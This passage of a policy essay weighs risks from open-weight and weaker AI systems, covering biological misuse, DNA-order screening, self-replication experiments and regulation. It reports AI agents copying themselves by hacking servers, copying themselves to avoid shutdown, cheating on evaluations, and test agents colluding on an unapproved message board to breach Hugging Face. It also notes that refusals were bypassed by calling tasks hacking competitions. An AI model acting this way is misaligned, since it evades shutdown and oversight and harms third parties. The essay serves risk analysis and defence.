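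| A stronger closed model with broken safeguards | 2.4% | Nothing |

The case in the last row is plausible. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, each of which worked for many kinds of harmful request. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the first model to beat every expert on SecureBio's virology test. An attacker who knew one of these methods might have got better help from Google's model than from any model that is free to download. But Google can repair its safeguards and close accounts. The attacker's best alternative to an open model then becomes weaker, so an open model that added no risk at release can start to add risk later.

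OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with o3. The release added a little biological ability relative to the open models and none relative to o3. The comparison with open models is more relevant to a person who had no access to o3 or whose questions o3 refused. The comparison with o3 is useful mainly because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below a fixed level of danger that doesn't depend on what rivals have published.

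Developers can also excuse a dangerous release by pointing to each other. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release only brings the danger forward by a few weeks. Both may be right, but the danger would arrive later if both waited. A government should therefore also assess the risk that would exist after all the expected releases.

Zhang argues that researchers should describe the attacker before they test the model, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A single figure for marginal risk would not show that the same model might be no help to a state laboratory, little help to a complete novice and a lot of help to a graduate student with six months to spare.

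### Checks on DNA orders

Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses, and the most important is DNA synthesis screening. Many companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. Those that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from Claude, a copy of GLM-5.2 stripped of its safeguards, or a textbook.

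An attacker can get around the screening of DNA orders by finding one seller that doesn't do it properly. Sellers also need to tell each other about suspicious customers. If each seller independently catches 95% of dangerous orders and an attacker can try ten sellers that don't share information, the chance that at least one order gets through is about 40%. An attacker with a laboratory machine that makes DNA could avoid screening altogether unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

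AI also makes screening harder. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could evade the screening software that sellers used. They worked with the software's suppliers to fix it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. SecureBio also tests whether models can help dangerous orders avoid detection. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of these tasks, but even then it usually gave a partly correct answer.

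Screening is a part of biological defence where a stronger model can help quickly. Developers can use the model to find weaknesses in the screening software, and sellers can install the fix within days. The fix helps only if sellers screen, and the law has been slow to require that.

In 2024 the White House issued a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from sellers that screen orders. It put no general duty on sellers and didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan that July again called for screening by companies that sell to federally funded institutions, and for sellers to share information about suspicious customers.

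Britain's 2024 guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a new Biotech Act. A US Senate bill in early 2026 would require American sellers to screen, but no federal law yet required all of them to do so. Even a law passed later in 2026 would take time to cover every seller, and it would not bind sellers abroad.

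Screening also doesn't stop people from getting a germ in other ways, such as stealing it from a laboratory. But a government can enforce screening by inspecting only a few hundred companies and their machines.

### A trial that would settle it

A better trial would recruit people who know some biology, including undergraduates with laboratory training and recent graduates, because they are more likely than complete novices to benefit. It would randomly assign them to four groups. The first would have only the internet, the second a closed frontier model with its safeguards on, the third the same model with its safeguards off, and the fourth the best open model with its refusals removed and good agent software added.

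All participants would carry out the whole process in one sequence, including planning and obtaining the materials, using harmless substitutes. They would have perhaps six months instead of eight weeks. Independent biosecurity experts would watch for danger and decide which details to publish. Measuring each step as well as the final result would help, since most participants may never finish.

The trial would have to be much larger than the one in 2025. If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, a trial needs about 320 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. If AI tripled the success rate, about 100 in each group would be enough. Such a trial would be expensive, but governments and laboratories are already making decisions about these models without the evidence it would provide.

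If the group with the open model did much better than the group with the internet, and the group with the safeguarded closed model did not, weaker systems would be undoing protection that the leading laboratories provide. If the unrestricted frontier model gave an advantage and the open model did not, open models would still be below the threshold, and repeating the trial with each generation would show how much time was left before they reached it. If neither gave an advantage, materials and hands-on skill would be the real barriers, at least for these models and participants.

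The defenders need a test as well. Public health teams could respond to simulated outbreaks, some with the strongest model available and some without it. Observers would record how many days each team took to notice the outbreak, identify the germ, choose a treatment and get supplies to hospitals. The exercise should use real suppliers and order times, because carrying out a plan may require a factory that takes a year to build, even if the team wrote the plan in an afternoon.

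## Loss of control of AI systems outside the leading laboratories

People can lose control of an AI system even when nobody wants to cause harm, whereas hacking and biological attacks start with someone who does. Somebody might tell a weaker system to make money online, then find that it ignores an order to stop, or that it has copied itself to machines they can't reach. The owner may have caused the problem unknowingly, since fine-tuning can accidentally give a model harmful aims.

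If an agent misbehaves on one computer, the owner can unplug the computer. To do lasting damage, the agent has to keep running despite attempts to stop it. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests, breaks this down into four abilities: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping those machines while people try to take them back.

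An open-weight model already has the first ability because it can download its own weights from Hugging Face, whereas a closed model would have to steal its weights from a laboratory that guards them.

### Surviving stronger opponents

Being weaker than the defenders is a far greater disadvantage for a runaway AI system than for a terrorist using a weak model. The terrorist can choose the day of the attack and needs to succeed only once, while the runaway system has to survive every day against defenders who choose when to strike. If they have a 10% chance of finding and removing it each week, it has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a year. The difference is especially large if defenders use aligned frontier models to search for the system.

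Copying improves the system's odds. Suppose each copy attacks *a* machines before somebody shuts it down, and each attack has a probability *s* of producing another working copy. The average number of new copies it leaves behind is

*R* = *a* × *s*

The copies die out if *R* is below 1 and can multiply if it is above 1, though many outbreaks will still fail early. In a simple model where copies spread and get shut down independently at constant rates, the descendants of a single copy die out with probability 1/*R*, which is 67% at *R* = 1.5. But if ten people each release one copy at that value of *R*, the chance that all ten lines die out is under 2%.

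METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The leading companies have since given the danger less weight in their safety rules. In 2026, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from its list of abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

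That may be reasonable for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. But developers of open models have more reason to test for replication, and they now have no example from Anthropic or OpenAI to follow.

### Tests of single skills

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings, and AISI thinks models are currently unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

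Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there, which the average doesn't show. This weakness matters if a system needs all four abilities in turn. A system with a 60% chance at each stage would get through all four about 13% of the time. One with a 95% chance at two stages and 25% at the other two would have the same average, but would get through only about 6% of the time.

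Money was also harder to get than the average suggests. Models sometimes persuaded simulated people to send them money, but in the original tests they failed every attempt to pass the identity checks that banks and similar services use. AISI expected better image generation to make these checks easier to fool. Renting a processor that can run a good small model costs $1–2 an hour, or roughly $9,000–18,000 a year for each copy, so a system that can't earn that much has to break into somebody else's machine.

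### Models that copied themselves

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process at once by telling each of 32 AI systems to make a separate, working copy of itself on another device. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters.

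The systems already had access to the other device, however, so they did not have to gain it, which is the hardest part. Installing software on a machine it is allowed to use is ordinary work for a programming assistant.

Air and colleagues, most of them at the safety group Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could also break into the server it copied a model to. The agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to steal a password, take control of the server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

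| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |

Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but their tasks differed too much for the scores to show that they are equally capable. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, smaller file and could hand the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 had to work alone and move about 119 gigabytes. The rise in scores from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 within a year is better evidence, because both models did the same task in the same way. If open models trail by less than a year, some should soon do about as well as Opus 4.6.

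In the most striking run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there broke into a machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. But this was a single demonstration, and when the researchers tried a similar autonomous chain with other Qwen models, only 6% of attempts produced even one working copy.

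Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports two objections from Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved in the research. He compared the test machines to "soft jelly"; the researchers had given each website a deliberate flaw and no defences. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

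Air and colleagues accept much of this. Their agents did not have to find a machine to attack, and every target had a powerful enough processor. The researchers think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck. Their website simulates what would happen with unlimited targets of this kind, and in one case Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call this an upper limit.

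We can use the formula for *R* to estimate how much these objections matter. Each copy in the experiment took up to an hour to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. That allows about 240 attempts per copy, so the system spreads only if *s* exceeds about 0.4%. The open models that succeeded at all did so in 6–33% of attempts, far above that threshold. But if only one in a hundred machines a copy tries is both vulnerable and powerful enough, *s* falls to between 0.06% and 0.33%, and the copies die out. They could still spread if they learned to rule out unsuitable machines quickly. If companies noticed the huge file transfers within a day, *s* would have to be above 4%.

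### Television boxes and refrigerators

Anthropic's researchers tested whether open models could spread without using company networks, by finding and breaking into cheap household devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that they got 15 inexpensive Android television boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete the full test. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps, but describes the tests as simplified.

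Anthropic estimates that if small models keep improving at the same rate, one that fits on low-cost devices could complete the process by the end of 2026. The company doesn't expect widespread copying right away. Both this projection and the assessment of GLM-5.3 come from a competitor of the companies that publish these models.

O'Reilly's objection about conspicuous transfers is weaker here because hardly anyone monitors a television box. Criminals already control many such devices without AI of this kind. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that Cybernews reported on in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. At 15 boxes per copy, a network of that size could run about 120,000 slow copies.

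Kimwolf also raises the question of how much risk a language model would add to that of ordinary malware. Ordinary malware is tiny compared with a language model, spreads easily and needs no graphics processor. A language model can also find a new way in when somebody closes the old one, or trick someone into handing over money. A model running slowly on television boxes may not be very good at either.

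### Whether anything would make a model try

Most of these experiments measured whether a system can copy itself when told to. It is less clear how often one would do so uninstructed. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system working on another task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself before they could. But Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as ability rose quickly.

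An AI agent doesn't need a strong motive to copy itself, however, because a person can instruct it to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control. But criminal use can easily lead to loss of control, since a criminal who releases a self-copying agent to steal money may be unable to stop it. Computer worms have spread beyond their makers' control in this way since the 1980s.

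Refusals offer little protection against that. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time in the first stage of Palisade's experiment, but the researchers could often get around this by calling the task a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone with the weights could also remove the refusals.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known case involved one of the leading laboratories. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks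 they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

The agents were trying to do well in a test and people were an obstacle, so they didn't need a wish for freedom or power to act as they did. METR had seen similar behaviour earlier in the year. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and explains that developers reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved.

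That earlier investigation covered the best internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the findings, says that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without the company's permission. METR didn't think these would survive a determined effort to shut them down. If the strongest models inside the best-equipped companies couldn't last then, weaker ones outside would probably have done worse against the same opponents, though they might never face them.

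A sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the Hugging Face breach to the way OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers, who claim no expertise in AI, add that every well-known incident has involved models in training or in tests designed to find their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

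This is a good argument against panic about ordinary chatbots, but it is much less reassuring about weaker systems. People who run stripped open models at home also do so without safeguards, and often without a secure test environment. The main thing most of them lack is the computing budget to run 1,200 agents at once.

The breach and the hundreds of break-ins by leading companies' agents that the Harvard Gazette reported support one part of the optimist's case, that failures of this kind appear first in frontier models. These incidents gave the world a warning while open models were still less capable.

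The leading companies run more agents, keep records and employ people to read them, and their failures make the news, so a smaller number of known incidents elsewhere doesn't show that weaker systems fail less often. If 100 serious incidents happened inside these companies and 100 outside, and people discovered and published half of those inside but only one in fifty of those outside, the public would hear about 50 from the companies and two from everyone else. Even OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and a hobbyist whose agent broke into a stranger's server might never find out.

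### Agents that anybody can assemble

People outside the leading laboratories have been letting AI agents act on their own since at least 2023, when a project called ChaosGPT instructed AutoGPT to destroy humanity. The attempt failed, as the models of the time were much too weak.

OpenClaw, the best-known recent example, is far more capable. Peter Steinberger built it alone as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025, according to the ADM+S Centre. Users install it on their own machines, where it can manage files, read email, shop online and remember what it learns. Some users bought separate computers so their agents could run day and night. *Agents Unleashed* reports that when an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, a discussion site for these agents, users directed more than a million of them to create accounts within about a week.

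That number shows how quickly people will give software wide access to their lives, but it is weak evidence of how independently the agents acted. The agents joined because their owners told them to, and much of what they posted came from prompts or personalities their owners had written.

An OpenClaw agent's identity consists mostly of text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one called SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's personality and values and is read at the start of every session. The agent's software is free to download, and the language model it uses can run elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, points out that such an agent could reproduce by copying a few of these files. It would not need to move the model's weights, so there would be no 100-gigabyte transfer to notice.

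In exchange, the agent depends on whoever runs the model. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can close the account, which stops every copy of the agent that uses it. This gives the leading laboratories power over systems that other people build, which supports the optimist's case. They lose that power when an open model becomes good enough to run the agent, because the agent's copies can then use any machine that has the weights.

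The essay compares these agents to computer viruses and doesn't expect them to threaten humanity's existence, but it warns that evolution could quickly make them worse, because the copies that spread best become the most common. This warning applies more to text files of instructions than to model weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) observes that a model that copies its file exactly doesn't evolve. When researchers let models alter their weights as they reproduced, the results broke down, froze, or improved a little and then stalled. An agent can, however, rewrite a page of instructions without breaking anything and keep the version that works.

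A population of agents could also become more capable without evolving, by downloading the next open model. Suppose a few thousand copies survive on neglected machines and do nothing worse than send spam. When a developer publishes a much better model, every copy whose hardware can run it can switch to it within days. A system that is too weak to cause a catastrophe when it escapes might therefore become able to cause one later, after people have got used to it. One commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* thought there would be enough time between full autonomous replication and a takeover. Whether the time is enough depends on whether defenders use it to remove the copies.

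### Signs of a system that can sustain itself

The most useful experiment would test agents without the help that Palisade gave its own. Researchers could put an agent in a closed network of several thousand machines with ordinary defences and not tell it which ones to attack. Only a few of the machines would be powerful enough to run the agent's model, and a security team with a frontier model would try to remove the agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a small step towards this, a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that agents are running.

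The researchers would then count the copies in each generation. Starting from 20 copies, a system with *R* = 0.8 would have about seven in its fifth generation, and one with *R* = 1.2 would have about 50. They would need to repeat the trial because chance matters a lot when there are few copies. If the security team wiped out every outbreak, the optimist would be right about this danger for that generation of models, at least on defended networks. A second trial without the team would show what happens on undefended networks.

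A model's ability to earn enough to keep running needs a separate test. One copy on a rented processor has to earn roughly $700–1,500 a month to cover its costs. An open model that earned that much for six months, without its owner adding money or passing identity checks for it, would have overcome an obstacle that stopped every model in AISI's original tests. Running a second copy as well would take about twice as much income.

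Outside the laboratory, investigators trying to tell whether an AI system is spreading on its own should look for copies that other copies installed, several generations deep, on machines belonging to unrelated owners. The number of infected machines would be poor evidence, because one person can install thousands of copies. The clearest sign would be copies that kept spreading for weeks after the person who released the first one had stopped helping, or had tried and failed to shut them down.

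## Where safety resources should go

Even if the leading laboratories align their own models, weaker systems will pose some risk. People who accept this still disagree about what to fund next. Some would keep devoting nearly all safety money and talent to the strongest models. Others would try to stop dangerous models from spreading. A third group expects them to spread anyway, and would use the months beforehand to repair software, stockpile masks and prepare power grid operators.

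### Keeping resources at the frontier

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues for preparing society, but she limits her argument to misuse. New technology has often put stronger tools into the wrong hands, and people have usually adapted. They have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, so Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. That is a strong reason to keep alignment researchers working on the most capable models, where a failure would be hardest to repair.

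The frontier is also easier to supervise, because inspectors can visit a dozen large computing clusters but not every basement where someone might build a weaker model. Training a frontier model currently takes a world-class cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner points out that export controls on chips can reduce the number of organisations able to build such a cluster, although they can't stop somebody from stacking eight processors in a basement.

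The main objection is that helping with a smallpox attack takes a fixed level of ability, which stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on. Toner has heard people reply that the frontier still matters most, because defenders could use a GPT-6-level model against GPT-5-level hacks, or design vaccines with a newer Claude against viruses designed with an older one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. A commenter on her post added that "automation isn't automatic", so using frontier models to defend against weaker ones takes preparation.

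Suppose a frontier model writes a repair for the control software of 1,000 water companies, and an engineer needs two days to test and install it at each one. Ten engineers would take 200 working days, or about nine months. If an open model can exploit the flaw after five months, many of the companies will still be exposed. A better frontier model would not help much, because the repair already exists. Adding ten more engineers would cut the time to about four and a half months.

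Money spent on frontier models therefore protects people from weaker ones only if somebody also pays for the last stage of the work.

### Stopping the spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the most dangerous AI abilities entirely out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors. The argument is that AI will make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and that enough people want to do such things that somebody will try. Nobody can reliably stop them at present, the argument continues, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts these premises but does not accept the conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to models with these abilities.

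Hendrycks and his co-authors would prevent access to dangerous AI by having governments track advanced chips and having developers guard their weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. They also propose a red line against publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities. This approach is attractive because a few developers are much easier to restrain than millions of users, and nobody can undo the release once weights are published.

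Toner objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. Governments could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she says, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

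Suppose that training a model to a dangerous level costs $1 billion today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Training would cost about $4 million after five years, which thousands of companies could afford, and about $17,000 after ten. A government enforcing the restriction would have to watch a few companies at first and a large share of the world's computers by the tenth year.

This is a good argument against trying to restrict a dangerous ability forever, but a much weaker one against delaying its spread by a year, and Toner supports such a delay. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation also want little more than a delay, because they expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly.

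### Opening models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers who had proved their identity and credentials could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work in roughly this way. Other users could run experiments on the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

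Giving the weights only to selected people still risks a leak, as happened with Meta's Llama in 2023. If 50 institutions hold a copy and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Closed environments avoid this risk but rule out some of the research that people want the weights for. A licence is a weak substitute. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

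Tiers also need a shared standard, because one company holding back a dangerous model does little to reduce the risk if another publishes an equally dangerous one. In May 2025, when Anthropic raised concerns about Claude Opus 4 and weapons, DeepSeek updated R1, which beat Opus 4 on combined benchmark scores reported that July. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody had an agreed test that could show whether it was.

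In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel find a similar problem after OpenAI released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. The two companies may have been right to think their models safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' judgment.

A consistent system of tiers might eventually keep some models out of every open tier. *Beyond the Binary* accepts this, even though most of the world would then have no access to those models. This is a serious drawback, because the people left out would include defenders in poorer countries as well as attackers.

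### The open letter of July 2026

The argument over restrictions became political after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against prohibiting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed early, and that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories when Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, and there were more than 270 by 3 August.

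*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement by several companies published by Microsoft, acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control them after release. Its main safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that outsiders can examine open models for faults, whereas relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The companies want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

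Many signatories have a commercial interest in this, because they sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. But the list also includes companies that would have to repair the damage from attacks, such as CrowdStrike, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks.

Amodei answered in a post published by Anthropic, which had not signed. He said the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorism, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to commit terrorism.

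He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the world's most powerful models and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one trained for an army. He ranks misuse and misaligned models second.

Amodei supports three measures instead of a ban. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. They would have to be global, so China would need to take part. Amodei thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons, because it has the same interest in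 preventing them.

The two sides agree that governments shouldn't ban open models as a category, and that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with improper distillation. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

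The companies and Amodei can both be right about different harms. Hugging Face needed a model it could run privately to investigate the July attack, which supports the companies' view. But a hospital waiting for vaccines gains little from a model as good as the attacker's, which supports Amodei's view.

The companies' preference for acting on demonstrated harms is harder to defend for open weights than for most products, because the harms are demonstrated only after it is too late to stop the release. Testing models before release is the better rule for the few near a danger threshold. But Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, and deciding that is most of the political difficulty.

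Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that the tests must assume that attackers will remove an open model's safeguards. The standard for approving a very capable open model could then be prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop such tests now, because a government that becomes alarmed and has no tests will probably stop the release.

### Whom the law reaches

Existing laws mostly apply to whoever trains a large model, and few people who build derivative systems do that. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the person or company that develops it and offers it in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when somebody who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification has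 to take more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

If the modifier doesn't know how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the most capable class) and a third of 10²³ for any other model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

These thresholds are enormous compared with the work of removing refusals. One of the methods described earlier cost less than $200. At $2 an hour, that pays for 100 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

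100 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 23,000 times as much. The Commission intends the rule to exclude most fine-tuning, so that small firms can adapt models without heavy paperwork. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that few current modifications should reach the threshold, although even modest fine-tuning can materially change what a model can do.

A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

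California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The bill New York's legislature passed that June also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

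A size threshold can miss models like DeepSeek's V3, which the company used to build R1. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold.

| Builder | Duties as a model provider in the EU | Duties under California's act |
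|---|---|---|
| Strips a downloaded model of its refusals | Almost never | None |
| Fine-tunes a model for legal or medical work | Almost never | None |
| Trains a new open model the size of V3 | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and more if the Commission designates the model | None |
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties, even if the model is open | Yes, with more above $500 million in revenue |
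| Writes agent software around somebody else's model | None for the software alone | None |

The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but the Act compares a model's abilities with those of "the most advanced models". A provider above the size threshold can also avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than those models. In Toner's terms, this standard is a frontier target. A model that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 might no longer rank among the most advanced by 2028, though it would be just as dangerous.

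Lowering the thresholds would mostly affect hobbyists and small firms. It wouldn't help much against criminals, who can download a model without telling anyone. The law has more influence over the original developer, who can test how the model behaves after tampering, and over businesses that host or sell models stripped of their safeguards. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers that break the rules, including providers of open models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

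### Preparing during the delay

Toner would use the limited time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model can help a novice attack a power grid. Until an open model can do the same, the public knows roughly what attackers will be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet. This period is the adaptation buffer. During it, grid operators would change how they protect their systems, software companies would build the new model's abilities into widely used defensive tools, and governments would plan how to restore services after a large attack.

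For biology, Toner suggests checks on access to key services and materials, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and research on treatments that work against many germs, such as a universal flu vaccine. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Many of the measures don't involve AI, so the defence doesn't rely entirely on good models beating bad ones.

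Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting an ability before it arrives. In the earlier example, the protection took twelve months to build and the lag was five months, so people were exposed for seven months. If a forecast lets defenders start three months before the frontier model arrives, the exposure falls to four months. Delaying open release by four months would then eliminate the remaining exposure.

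A temporary restriction and a programme of preparation work better together, because a delay without preparation only postpones the danger. Such a delay could even make things worse if it encouraged governments to put off preparing.

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. Eighteen months later, open models have probably reached the level that first worried Anthropic, and no federal law requires all American DNA sellers to screen orders. If Toner was right about when the buffer began, much of it has passed without mandatory screening, one of the most obvious protections.

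She raises the strongest objection to her approach herself. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" then. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

Several threats are worse than one because later threats have to wait while the team deals with earlier ones. Suppose a new threat appears every six months, people are exposed to it after a five-month lag, and the same team needs twelve months to deal with each threat. The team can start on the first threat at once, so people are exposed to it for seven months. By the time the fifth threat appears, the team is two years behind, so people are exposed to that threat for 31 months. Hiring a second team would prevent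 the backlog, but making the lag slightly longer would not.

Preparation has a political advantage that partly makes up for this. A global restriction fails if one important country stays out, but a city can improve its hospitals' computers regardless of what China or the United States decides. Özcan and her co-authors propose connecting the specialists with the AI testers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has a scientific board that studies how new technology affects chemical weapons treaties. Such bodies could tell AI institutes which abilities to test for, and learn from them early which ones are coming.

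Preparation could also keep open models from being restricted in a panic. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the June ban on Mythos came less than two weeks after the White House created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. They expect national security agencies to win the argument for a clampdown whenever nobody can offer another response. Officials with tests, stockpiles and repair teams ready would have other options.

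### Dividing the next $100 million

Let *a* be the chance that a frontier failure causes a catastrophe, and *b* the chance that weaker systems cause one if the frontier holds. The total risk is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *a* is 10%, and compare a small *b* with a large one.

| Risk from weaker systems (*b*) | Total risk at the start | After halving *a* | After halving *b* |
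|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
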